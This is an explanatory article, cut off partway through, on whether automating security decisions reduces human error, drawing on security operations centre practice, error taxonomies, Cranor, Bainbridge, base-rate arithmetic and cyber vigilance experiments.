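# Human error and automated enforcement in computer security: does removing people reduce vulnerabilities?

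## Security work, human error and automated enforcement

Computer security means keeping unauthorised people out of an organisation's machines, networks and data, and keeping those systems running. Much of it consists of everyday decisions, such as when to install an update, or whether an odd connection from a campus laptop is an intruder or a student's hobby project. People sometimes get these decisions wrong, and security managers have long attributed a large share of break-ins to "human error". One long-standing proposal is to hand the decisions to machines, which do not get tired or bored. But "automation" can mean anything from a program that rejects weak passwords to one that disconnects a hospital ward from the network, and people in quite different jobs make the errors it is meant to prevent.

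### From alert to response

A large organisation usually relies on a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches its networks and computers for attacks and responds to them. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit research company MITRE, describes the SOC as the focal point for this work. There are thousands of SOCs, and according to MITRE no two are organised in exactly the same way. Some small firms have no standing team, a university may run one central SOC, and organisations of every size pay an outside company to monitor their systems.

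Analysts are the SOC workers who judge what comes in, and one case shows most of what they do. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe fourteen months inside the SOC of a large university, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts, and reproduce one of its tickets with the identifying details removed. On 6 July 2026, at 14:01 UTC, a sensor recorded a computer inside the university connecting to an outside address. The traffic was encrypted, but connections of this kind begin by sending the destination's name unencrypted. The name was four common words joined by hyphens, followed by trycloudflare.com. Names like that belong to tunnels run by the internet company Cloudflare, which people use to reach a machine on a private network from outside. A student might open one to show a friend a half-finished website, but the hacking group BlueAlpha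 uses them to send instructions to computers it has taken over. A rule in the monitoring software matched the name and produced an alert, the warning that a security tool raises when activity fits a rule or looks unusual.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of tool that raise alerts, including intrusion detection systems, endpoint detection and response (software that watches individual computers), and security information and event management, or SIEM, which gathers logs from many sources and looks for connections between them. The paper clearly distinguishes this detection from the screening that follows, when a person or a program decides which alerts deserve attention. Screening depends on detection, because an attack that matches no rule never becomes an alert, and even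 a well-rested analyst will not find it in the queue.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computer system. An incident is an occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system, or that breaks the law or the organisation's security rules. The tunnel connection was an event, and a person had to find out whether it was also an incident.

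That person is normally a tier 1 analyst, who triages alerts by investigating each one briefly and then closing it or passing it up. At the university, the analyst checks the outside address against services that record malicious ones, and searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it. The machine's network address is temporary, so the analyst has to look up which device was using it, then find the owner in a register of devices. Each query uses the result of the one before. Analysts spend much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next and waiting, according to Banstola and colleagues, and only a small fraction of the time making judgements.

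An analyst can make two kinds of mistake with an alert. Closing an alert about a real attack can let the attack continue, because a closed alert may get no further review, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. Escalating harmless activity takes up the attention of more senior staff. For alerts about Cloudflare tunnels, the deciding fact at this university was that students run their own devices, so it is not unusual for a student to open a tunnel. The analysts knew this, but none of the SOC's tools recorded it. The same alert in a bank's offices should cause more concern.

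An alert like this is a benign trigger, meaning that the rule correctly matched the pattern it describes but the activity had a legitimate explanation. A false positive is an alert that wrongly labels harmless activity as an attack, as when a malware signature happens to match a few bytes of a photograph. A more precise signature would prevent the alert about the photograph but not the one about the tunnel, because recognizing the tunnel as legitimate requires knowing a fact about the university.

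If the analyst escalates, tier 2 staff investigate in depth. Tier 3 staff do forensic work and hunt for intruders who set off no alarm. The response might be to cut the machine off from the network, block the domain or disable the owner's account. Many SOCs write such steps down beforehand in a playbook. MITRE wants analysts to have enough structure to work consistently and promptly, but still be free to act on intuition and experience. NIST notes that removing an intruder at once gets people back to work, while watching for longer can show how far the intrusion reaches. A drastic step, such as shutting down a critical service, may need a decision from the organisation's leadership.

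### Whose error, and what kind

At least four groups are blamed for human error in computer security. Users open attachments and choose passwords. Administrators set up machines, grant access and install updates. Developers write the software, and analysts judge the alerts. Someone writing up a breach can blame human error whether an employee typed a password into a fake login page, an administrator left a database open to the internet, a developer forgot to check the length of an input or an analyst closed a genuine alert, though these mistakes have little in common.

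A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software or its set-up that an attacker can use. Most flaws come from developers and administrators. A user who gives away a password lets an attacker in, but the software may be working as designed. An analyst who misses an alert doesn't create a flaw, but fails to stop someone who may already be using one. Replacing analysts with machines could therefore leave the number of flaws unchanged and still be worth doing.

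The usual terms for types of error come from *Human Error* (1990), by the psychologist James Reason. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines a slip as an action that differs from what the person intended. For example, an administrator might mean to block one address but click the row below it. A lapse is a failure of memory. The administrator might install an urgent update on nineteen servers and forget the twentieth.

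A mistake is an error in which someone carries out a plan as intended, but the plan is wrong. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor gives the example of a user who judges whether an attachment is safe by whether he knows the sender. This seemingly prudent plan fails if a friend's computer catches a worm that emails itself to everyone in her address book.

A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. In *Safe and Sound*, Brostoff and Sasse imagine a company that requires encryption for files about mergers, and whose chairman leaves his files unencrypted because proving his identity to the software each time is too much trouble. He does not want the files to leak. HSE also describes violations as usually well-meaning, and finds that they often occur where the equipment or the task is badly designed.

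The remedies differ too. According to HSE, training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, because they happen to practised people doing familiar work that needs little concentration, but better design makes them less common. Training is the key to avoiding mistakes, while violations call for rules that people can follow. A machine that applies the same rule every time will not skip the twentieth server, but if the rule is a mistake, the machine will repeat it on all twenty.

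Real behaviour does not always fit one type. Brostoff and Sasse give the example of the record of recent logins that a Unix computer shows users when they sign in. Most users ignore it, so they would not notice that somebody had used their account in the middle of the night. Ignoring the record could be a failure of attention, or a routine violation, since users are presumably supposed to read it. It could also be what Reason's model calls a latent failure, a weakness in a system that does no damage until something else sets it off, as opposed to an active failure, which is the act of the person on the spot. Brostoff and Sasse also look for latent failures behind the chairman's behaviour, from his motives up through line management to the board's decisions.

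Some critics object both to the phrase "human error" and to the saying that users are the weakest link in security. They compare this to safety engineering in the 1980s, when pilots and plant operators were blamed for accidents even though their instruments gave them misleading cues or their tasks were beyond anyone's ability. In their view, calling a failure "human error" identifies the last person to touch the system but doesn't explain what caused the failure.

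### Where machines can take over

In automated enforcement, a machine applies a security rule without asking a person at the time. People still write the rule and decide how suspicious something must look before the machine acts. NIST tells organisations to tune their monitoring until false positives and missed attacks fall to acceptable levels, and people decide which levels are acceptable. Automated enforcement moves that decision earlier and often gives it to a different person, who may work for a different company.

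A machine can enforce a rule at three points:

- Before an attack, it can prevent a flaw or close one. A code repository refuses a change that contains a known dangerous pattern, or a computer installs a patch overnight.
- During an attack, it can block. A firewall drops incoming traffic that matches the signature of known malware.
- After a break-in, it can respond, by isolating the infected computer or disabling the stolen account.

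These correspond loosely to the functions that NIST calls Protect, Detect and Respond, although blocking involves some detection as well as protection. The harm from a wrong decision varies between them. A repository that rejects a harmless change may delay a developer by an hour, whereas a defence that isolates a server by mistake may stop customers' payments.

Cranor recalls that early antivirus programs asked the user what to do about every virus they detected, while many later ones repaired or quarantined the file by default. She concludes more generally that designers should keep people out of the loop wherever feasible.

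The loop in that phrase is the cycle of noticing something, deciding and acting. A person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop watches and can intervene, and a person out of the loop has no part in the action as it happens. The user was in the loop with the early antivirus programs. Different people can also be in different positions with the same software. Quarantine by default takes the user out of the loop, but an analyst is on it if the SOC sees each quarantine and can release the file.

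One person can also hold different positions at different steps of the same job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. For analysts at the university SOC, for example, Banstola and colleagues built an assistant that uses a large language model to investigate a ticket and draft the report.

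| Stage | In the case of the tunnel alert | Who does it when the analyst uses the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | Look up the outside address, find the internal machine and its owner | The assistant, which chooses and runs the searches itself |
| Analysing it | Judge whether the tunnel is hostile | The assistant drafts a verdict, and the analyst keeps or changes it |
| Choosing an action | Close, escalate or block | The assistant recommends, and the analyst decides |
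| Acting | Close the ticket, cut off the machine | People only, since the assistant can read records but change nothing |

The analyst here is in the loop for every decision that affects the network, but mostly out of it while the assistant gathers evidence, because nobody approves the individual searches. The term "human in the loop" fairly describes the whole arrangement but doesn't distinguish between the two stages. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. An analyst who used to collect the evidence now has to check evidence that a program collected, which is a different task and may require different skills.

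### Three claims about the benefit

Advocates of automation often conflate the claims that it leaves fewer flaws, leads to fewer successful attacks, and causes less total harm. Any one of these can be true while another is false.

A firm that repairs nine out of ten software flaws may suffer as many break-ins as before if the tenth is the one attackers use. An attacker with a stolen password may not need a software flaw at all. Conversely, a good filter can block attacks on an unrepaired flaw, which reduces successful attacks without reducing the number of flaws.

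Harm is a further step away, because incidents vary so much in what they cost. NIST credits protective measures with two separate effects, lowering the number of incidents and reducing the damage from those that still occur, for instance by making it harder for an intruder to move from one machine to the next. Automation might achieve either without the other. It can also do damage of its own when it blocks legitimate work or takes down a system that was healthy. Total harm over a year is then roughly

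N × D + S

where N is the number of successful attacks, D the average damage from each, and S the damage that the defence itself does.

An automatic defence can reduce both flaws and successful attacks while increasing a firm's total losses. In an invented example, a firm suffers ten break-ins a year at £50,000 each, or £500,000. It installs a defence that closes many of its flaws and halves the break-ins, reducing the damage from attacks to £250,000 a year. But once every four years, the defence wrongly shuts off the firm's own payment system at a cost of £1.2 million, an average of £300,000 a year. The firm's average annual loss therefore rises from £500,000 to £550,000.

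The firm's security records might never show the loss. NIST defines an incident as an event that jeopardises a system "without lawful authority" or breaks a law or a security rule. When a defensive tool that the firm installed shuts off the payment system under a rule that the firm approved, it arguably does neither, so anyone who counted only incidents would record an improvement despite the loss.

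## The arguments for and against taking people out

The usual case for taking people out of security decisions is a comparison: if a program would get a decision wrong less often than a person, the program should make it. Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked this up into a full argument in 2008, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Many secure systems rely on people for critical steps, and people often fail at them.
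2. Software is generally more accurate and predictable than people, and does not get tired or bored.
3. Where software is likely to decide better than the person would, designers should therefore let it decide.
4. For some tasks, software cannot replace the person, or would cost too much.
5. For those tasks, designers should work out how people are likely to fail, and build the system to help them succeed.

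To show that people often fail, Cranor cites a 2006 survey in which security managers attributed about 60% of breaches to human error, up from 47% a year earlier. The survey recorded managers' opinions, and such a large rise in one year is more likely to reflect a change in how they assigned blame, or in who answered, than a sudden increase in carelessness. She also cites user studies, which are stronger evidence. In one, a quarter of the participants said they had not noticed warning symbols in a browser toolbar, although the researchers had told them to look.

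Cranor says the claim about software holds only "generally", and she gives exceptions. People may know the context of an email that looks odd to a program. They can apply a policy with too many special cases to write down as code. Some systems need a person to insert a card or keep a secret, and full automation can be too restrictive, too slow or too expensive. A list like this goes out of date, though. In 2008, her example of something people did better than computers was recognising faces in a crowd.

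Her argument therefore gives designers a test to apply to each task, and the result depends on error rates that somebody has to measure.

### Finding out why a person fails

Cranor offers a checklist for the tasks that stay with people. When non-experts take a security action, a message such as a warning, a training course or a written policy has usually prompted them. The designer traces that message from its source to the user's action and looks for places where it can fail.

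| Where it can fail | What the designer asks | An example from Cranor's paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interference | Does anything stop the message arriving? | Internet Explorer's milder warning about fake sites appeared a few seconds late, and typing in the page dismissed it |
| Delivery | Does the user notice it and read on? | Some users took a warning for an ordinary "page not found" message |
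| Understanding | Does the user know what it means and what to do? | Some users thought the fake site had a temporary fault |
| Application | Will the user remember it and see when it applies? | A trained user may spot a fake email but not a fake message sent another way |
| Intentions | Does the user believe it and care? | One user reasoned that a site could not be so bad if the browser offered to open it anyway |
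| Capabilities | Can the user do what it demands? | Most people cannot memorise all the passwords they need |
| Behaviour | Does the action work, and could an attacker predict it? | Students choosing faces as a graphical password tended to pick attractive ones of their own race |

Separating these failures helps because they need different remedies. A user who overlooked one warning may notice a more conspicuous one, but a more conspicuous warning cannot help anyone remember passwords.

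The checklist is part of a longer procedure. Designers list the tasks that depend on people, automate what they can, look for likely failures in the remaining tasks and try to prevent them. Then they repeat the process. They may reject a program in the first round because it makes too many mistakes, then adopt it in the second after finding that people make more.

Cranor applies this to browser warnings about phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away their passwords. The Firefox warning blocked the page until the user chose to override it, and most users who read such warnings heeded them. Some users misunderstood the warning and tried to get past it by clicking the emailed link again and again, but the design still protected them because they never reached the site. Cranor suggests that removing the override might be better still if the browser rarely blocked genuine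 sites, but the browser makers believed they had to offer an override.

Passwords are harder to automate. A computer can easily generate random ones, a task users do badly, but users then have to remember them, and random strings are the kind people remember worst. Cranor prefers to reduce the number of passwords, for instance by letting one login serve several systems.

Cranor deliberately left the relations between the checklist's parts vague, and she said that its usefulness still needed validation. The checklist also fits ordinary users better than analysts, who often act without waiting for a message.

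### Context, certainty and speed

In *Security Automation Considered Harmful?*, Edwards, Poole and Stoll (2007) doubt that better technology alone would make automatic decisions suit the people they affect. They focus on end users, who have computers in order to do other work. They recommend automation for blocking known malicious code and for inspecting network traffic that arrives faster than anyone could read it. But many security decisions depend on circumstances that nobody can list in advance, such as how far to trust an unfamiliar online shop. Social circumstances are even harder to write into a rule. In one organisation, staff sometimes left emails unencrypted because they feared colleagues would think them paranoid.

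The strength of this objection depends on why the program lacks the context. Better software reduces the problem if the program couldn't interpret a messy situation, but it may not help if nobody has recorded the relevant fact. At the university SOC, a program would have had to learn about students' tunnels from the analysts or from their past decisions.

An automatic system that is right nearly every time still needs a way to handle the exceptions. It can ask the user, but a user shielded from security decisions has had no practice making them. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a firewall that asks whether a music player may contact a numbered address on a numbered port. The system can also proceed without asking, often because it cannot detect its own error. A spam filter that permanently deletes messages may work well for months, but many people will turn it off the first time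 it deletes an important one.

Edwards and colleagues therefore want users to be able to see what the system has done, correct it and override it when necessary. This is their main disagreement with Cranor, who otherwise refers her readers to their guidelines. An override lets users reach a genuine website that the browser has blocked by mistake, but it also lets users who have misunderstood the warning go on to a fake one. General principles can't show which happens more often, because that depends on the particular browser and its users.

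The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Security Orchestration and Incident Response* (2017) that organisations can automate only what they are certain about. He thought that antivirus software, firewalls, patching and login systems met this standard, but that responding to a break-in did not, because responders rarely know everything that is going on and face an opponent who adapts. He wanted computers to gather information and carry out steps people already understood, an arrangement he called orchestration. Schneier had a commercial interest in the matter, since his company, by then part of IBM, sold software to human response teams.

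Taken literally, Schneier's rule would forbid almost all automation. He says that none of his successful examples is perfect. They are right almost all the time, and other systems handle their mistakes. A low error rate and a means of recovery make a more usable standard than certainty, and this is close to what Edwards and colleagues propose.

Schneier's view of automation has since shifted. In 2017 he called full automation of incident response science fiction that might come true in his readers' children's lifetimes. By February 2026, in the interview *How AI can boost defenders* (Rosenblatt, 2026), he expected systems that constantly attack, update and patch themselves. That July, he wrote in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier, 2026) that any solution to AI-driven hacking would involve using AI for defence. He kept some reservations. *Autonomous AI Hacking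 and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025) had warned that customers who let AI patch a product without the maker's approval would face questions about whether the patch was correct, whether it worked with their other software and who was liable if it did not.

He changed his mind because of speed, which is a different argument for automation from Cranor's comparison of error rates. If an attacker can finish in seconds, an analyst who needs ten minutes will be too late however good her judgement is, and a less accurate program may still do more good. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Can Help Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) called for defensive agents that react faster than any human. Organisations have held back for fear of interrupting their own business. The head of one security firm told CRN for *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*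 that people worry about being fired if they cut off the chief executive's email. Such firms sell automation, so they have a reason to call that caution outdated, but the trade-off they describe is real. As attacks get faster, an organisation should be willing to accept more wrong blocks.

### What the remaining operator has to do

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered the same proposal from the position of the operator who remains. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mostly about industrial plants whose designers regarded the operators as unreliable. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one expected. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator will automate the tasks he knows how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks. The designer may have given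 little thought to helping anyone do them.

Taking over when the automatic system fails is one of these jobs. It calls for more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, but the operator has had less practice. Bainbridge writes that manual control becomes clumsy without use, that knowledge of how the plant behaves fades because people retrieve best what they use often, and that the operator lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

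The loss of manual skill matters little in a security operations center, where an analyst can disable an account with a few clicks. The other losses carry over more easily. Suppose that software closes all the routine alerts and passes on only the strange ones. An analyst who used to see a dozen harmless network tunnels a week now sees none, and so has a poorer sense of what a harmless one looks like when a doubtful case arrives. Bainbridge feared that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by hand and that their successors would never acquire. New analysts could similarly fail to acquire skills if they never work through ordinary alerts. Airlines have a similar worry about pilots who seldom fly by hand.

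The operator's other job is to watch the automatic system in case it goes wrong. Staying attentive is difficult, but Bainbridge called the task impossible for another reason. The designer installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the person cannot check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the results look acceptable in general.

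Her paper mainly argues about mechanisms, with scattered studies as support, and doesn't estimate how much harm those mechanisms do. A plant could have every problem she describes and still be safer than it was under manual control. She also supported automation in some cases. She wrote that when a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic whatever it costs, and that if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences are unacceptable, the plant shouldn't be built. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would let the machine do it. By that standard, automatically disconnecting one employee's laptop is easy to defend, unlike disconnecting a hospital ward.

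For slower failures, Bainbridge suggested regular spells of manual control or simulator practice, and automatic systems that fail obviously. In *When /bin/sh Strikes Back*, a talk for engineers who run large software services, Reed (2020) adapts this advice by recommending drills with simulated failures. Bainbridge thought operators of the most successful automatic systems might need the most practice, because they so rarely have to step in. This practice costs money, so an organisation that automates to employ fewer skilled people may save less than it expects.

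The design researcher Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, replied that poor feedback causes the trouble, not automation itself. He asked the reader to imagine an airline captain who hands control first to an autopilot and then to a human co-pilot. The captain has stopped flying in both cases, but if the plane begins to pull to one side, the autopilot silently corrects until it no longer can, while the co-pilot will probably mention that something seems odd. An automatic defence could likewise alert the security operations centre that it has blocked three times as many connections as usual this morning, well before anyone complains.

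Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to give such feedback well, and said that sounding many alarms was the wrong way. He thought the machines of his day were at an awkward intermediate level, able to take over the work but not to handle abnormal cases or explain themselves, and that designers should make them either simpler or more intelligent. In a later paper on cars, *The Human Side of Automation*, he called full automation good and partial automation the dangerous stage on the way to it. If he is right, Bainbridge's ironies are an argument for getting through that stage quickly. But attackers keep inventing abnormal cases, so a security team may never be sure that the stage is over.

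Keeping people and supporting them better has ironies too. Bainbridge used "irony" for a solution that makes the problem bigger, and *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies the term to training, procedures and design as well as to automation. For example, a written procedure cannot cover every event, and Bainbridge found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

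### The people who write the rules

People still write the rules that automated systems enforce, although both sides have so far mostly assumed that automation takes somebody out. Who writes them depends on how rigid the system is. Edwards and colleagues distinguish policies that a programmer has built into the code, policies that somebody such as an administrator or an outside company sets, and policies that adapt as the system runs, as in a spam filter that learns from the messages it receives.

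Rule writers also make errors. Bainbridge named designers' errors as a major source of trouble in automated plants, though she could give no figures because those who had collected them were reluctant to publish. Strauch (2017), in a review also titled *Ironies of Automation*, places Bainbridge's paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, when managers and regulators called for designers to eliminate human error by eliminating operators. Strauch, a former American accident investigator, concludes that removing operators from a system does not remove the possibility of human error.

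The people who write a rule may also have different goals from the people it affects. Edwards and colleagues cite a large Canadian telecommunications company that blocked its subscribers from visiting the website of the telecommunications workers' union. The filter presumably did what its owner wanted, so making it more accurate would not have helped the subscribers. Most conflicts are milder. For example, an administrator who has to clean up after a break-in will tend to prefer strict controls, and an employee who finds that those controls get in the way will look for a way round them.

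These points refute the claim that automation eliminates human error, but much of Cranor's argument still holds. She never claimed that automation would remove everyone. Her procedure compares users with developers, by checking whether users know something that would let them decide better than a developer could through a default setting. A developer can spend a week on a decision that a user would make in two seconds while trying to do something else, and colleagues can review and test the developer's work. Bainbridge herself observes that people solve problems impressively well without time pressure and less well with it. Writing a rule in advance lets developers decide under less pressure, but they have to do it before anyone knows the details of the case.

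### Illustration: when attacks are rare

A well-made rule can lose its advantages when attacks are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a network produces 100,000 events a day, 10 of them attacks, a base rate of one in 10,000. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
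| Harmless events | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |

The detector raises about 1,010 alarms a day, of which about 10 are genuine, so the chance that any one alarm is real is just under 1% (9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 999.9)). If the machine blocks everything it flags, it will stop nearly every attack but also block about 1,000 harmless events a day. Leaving other effects aside, automatic blocking is worthwhile only if the average attack would do over 100 times as much damage as the average wrong block.

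People tend to overlook this effect because they hear "99% accurate" and forget how many harmless events there are, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces it with a medical test that has the same accuracy and base rate, then applies it to a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine, a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag at most about one harmless record in 100,000. At the same false alarm rate, a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions would still have about 58% genuine alarms. The share of alarms that are genuine therefore depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate.

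Axelsson stresses that his starting figures are assumptions. When he compared his requirement with published tests, a few detectors came close to it, while others raised false alarms at ten to a thousand times the required rate. Those results are about 25 years old, but his equation applies to any detector, including one that uses AI.

A low base rate is a problem for human analysts too. In the invented example, an analyst who spent five minutes on each of the 1,010 alarms would need 84 hours to review one day's alarms, so the firm would have to employ more than ten analysts or leave most alarms unread. A low base rate is a reason to distrust immediate blocking on a single weak signal, whether a person or a program does it.

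One reply is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* models how long a defender should wait after an alarm, and in its simulations a simple waiting rule did better than several common policies. In the invented example, a second test would reduce the 1,010 flagged events to about 10 attacks and 10 harmless events if it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently. Real tests often share their mistakes, because the same unusual features of an event trigger both. Waiting also gives an intruder more time, which is a problem for anyone who automated to respond faster.

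### Illustration: many small failures or one large one

Automation also changes whether sites fail separately or together. In another invented example, a company has 1,000 sites, each with an administrator who sets up the local defences. Each site has a 1% chance per year of an error that takes it offline, and the errors are independent. The expected number of site failures is 1,000 × 0.01, or 10 a year. The company then replaces the administrators' decisions with one central rule, which has a 0.1% chance per year of a fault that takes all 1,000 sites offline together. The expected number of site failures falls to 0.001 × 1,000, or one a year.

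On average, the central rule causes a tenth as many site failures as the administrators do. It is also better in almost every individual year, since it fails only one year in 1,000, while a year without a failure would be rare under the administrators. But when the central rule fails, all 1,000 sites fail together. Under the administrators, the chance of more than 30 sites failing in one year is below one in a million, and the failure of all 1,000 is practically impossible.

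Engineers call this a common-mode failure, one fault that disables many systems at once because they share a component or rule. Real security products have caused such failures. How much they matter depends on whether 1,000 simultaneous failures do more harm than 1,000 separate ones. They often do, because the company cannot send customers to a working site or bring in technicians from the next town. If harm rises with the square of the number of sites down at once, so that two together are four times as bad as one, the average yearly harm is about 110 units under the administrators and 1,000 under the central rule, even though the central rule causes only a tenth as many failures.

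A company can learn little about this danger from a good record. A rule with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has a 99% chance of going ten years without a failure. If the yearly chance were 1%, the rule would be no better on average than the administrators, but it would still have a 90% chance of doing so. The company could not tell from experience which chance was the real one, and each year without a failure would make its managers more confident.

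Schneier's 2017 essay recommends decentralised systems when things are uncertain, and the example shows how they can help. Suppose the company uses two different rules, each covering 500 sites and each with the same 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. It still loses an average of one site a year, but it loses all 1,000 only if both rules fail in the same year. The chance of that is one in a million if their faults are independent. The drawback is that the company has two rules to maintain.

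A staged rollout is usually cheaper. It sends a change to a few machines first, and to the rest only if those keep working. If ten sites try the rule first and the fault shows up immediately, the company loses ten sites instead of 1,000. A staged rollout doesn't protect against a fault that stays hidden until a later date, or until an unusual input reaches every site at once.

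## Laboratory experiments on fatigue, overload and rare attacks

Bainbridge based her claim that people struggle to keep watching an automatic system on research that began with British radar operators in the Second World War. The operators started to miss submarines after about half an hour at the screen, even though they were trained and had good reason to care. The psychologist Norman Mackworth turned their job into a laboratory task. Volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and pressed a button whenever it jumped two steps at once. Correct detections fell by 10% in the first half hour. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement.

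Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) retell this history in *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*. They found only three experimental tasks that imitated watching a security console, all belonging to the US Air Force.

### Forty minutes at a simulated console

In *Cyber Vigilance* (2016), Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues tested 24 volunteers, a mix of base staff and local people, at an air force base in Ohio. Each volunteer watched two lists of internet addresses, shown with port numbers, which identify the service a connection is meant for. At each update, a new entry appeared at the top of each list and the oldest dropped off the bottom. An "attack" was a new entry whose address and port both matched an entry already in the same list, and volunteers had three seconds to report it by pressing the space bar. After 15 minutes of training with spoken feedback, they watched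 for 40 minutes without feedback.

The researchers varied the pace (8 or 16 updates a minute) and the share of updates that contained an attack (5% or 20%), and assigned six people at random to each combination.

| Updates a minute | Share with an attack | Detected, minutes 1–10 | Minutes 11–20 | Minutes 21–30 | Minutes 31–40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 5% | 87.5% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 75.0% |
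| 8 | 20% | 95.8% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 5% | 60.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% | 43.8% |
| 16 | 20% | 77.1% | 77.6% | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| All volunteers | | 80.2% | 81.4% | 79.8% | 69.1% |

Pace made the largest difference. Volunteers detected 88.8% of attacks at the slow pace and 66.5% at the fast one, though the fast pace still allowed almost four seconds per update. In pilot tests, people could not do the task effectively at 24 updates a minute, the rate researchers usually use to separate slow from fast in simpler vigilance tasks.

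Rare attacks were harder to catch, but apparently only under time pressure. At the slow pace, the two groups did about equally well, averaging 88.5% and 89.1%. At the fast pace, volunteers caught 77.2% of attacks when they were common and 55.7% when they were rare. The evidence that rarity matters more at the fast pace fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Detection stayed near 80% for half an hour and then dropped to 69%. Sawyer and colleagues suggest that 30-minute shifts would help. The data support this only modestly, because nobody in the experiment took a break and the group with frequent attacks at the fast pace did not decline. The numbers are also small. In the group with rare attacks at the slow pace, the six people each saw four attacks in ten minutes, or 24 altogether, so the fall from 95.8% to 75% means that they caught 18 attacks instead of 23.

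The volunteers also found the job tiring. On a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, they rated their workload at an average of 47.6 at the slow pace and 59.6 at the fast one.

It is doubtful how much this reveals about analysts. Few if any of the volunteers were professional analysts, and the task required no knowledge of security. Sawyer and colleagues concede that software could have found the matches, but they meant the task to represent a new kind of attack, which people have to catch by eye until somebody writes a rule for it. However, a pattern simple enough to teach in 15 minutes is usually simple enough to write as a rule. The display also moved on whether or not the volunteer had finished, whereas the university analyst with the tunnel alert could look up the address, check who owned the machine and return to the alert. Sawyer and colleagues reply that the numbers of alerts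 and staff set the overall pace in real work too. That is true, but an analyst with a queue can still spend twenty minutes on an alert that looks odd.

The experiment is therefore most relevant to monitoring live traffic, which organisations already leave largely to detection software. It supports that choice but does not quite prove it, because the researchers compared people only with other people, not with software.

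### Professionals at the screen

Professionals' performance also declines over time, at least on a simple task. McIntire and colleagues ran the first of the Air Force experiments in 2013 with 20 military and civilian cyber defenders, who each did four 40-minute sessions. They watched for three memorised suspicious combinations of address and port, and for a graph of network traffic to cross a red line. Their blinking and pupil size changed as their performance fell, so McIntire's team proposed that supervisors could use an eye tracker to see when somebody needs a rest. Guidetti and colleagues object that the task left out eight of the eleven core skills that the US Department of Defense lists for this work.

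They then built a more realistic task, the Western Australian Cyber Defence Task, and described it in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (2023). The 25 participants were working or trainee analysts, with five to six years' experience on average. Each had three screens to handle at once:

- The left screen showed 16 icons for decoy files, planted to attract data thieves. An icon flickered between green and red when somebody touched its file, and the participant had to press two keys.
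- The centre screen held a queue of alerts, which the participant rated using a scale of priorities learned beforehand.
- The right screen counted the alerts from each address on bar charts. When a bar crossed a line, the participant had to report the address.

Each participant did two one-hour sessions. In one, the researchers kept every task setting at its hardest throughout. The other began easy and became steadily harder, as the icons flickered at a rate that was harder to see, events came faster and participants had more to remember.

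Guidetti and colleagues expected performance to fall over time. It fell in the session that became harder, but 24 of the 25 participants improved in the session that was hard throughout. The researchers took this contrast as a sign that the task was a valid test of vigilance. A simpler reading is that people do worse when a task gets harder. By the end of the session that became harder, the icons were flickering 48 times a second, about the limit of what the eye can detect, so a participant could miss one without being tired. The steady session is the better test of fatigue, and performance did not decline overall during that hour of demanding work, perhaps because the participants were still learning the task.

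An hour is also short. The researchers wanted longer sessions, but their participants had jobs to go back to.

### Why detection falls

A person who starts to miss attacks may have become worse at telling them from harmless activity, or may tell them apart as well as before but want stronger evidence before responding. Psychologists separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, which assumes that each event gives the observer some amount of evidence for an attack. Attacks usually give more evidence than harmless events, but some harmless events give more than some attacks. Sensitivity is the difference between the average evidence from attacks and from harmless events, measured in units of their spread. The criterion is the amount of evidence the observer needs before responding.

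Researchers estimate both from the hit rate H, the share of attacks that the observer reports, and the false alarm rate F, the share of harmless events that she reports:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

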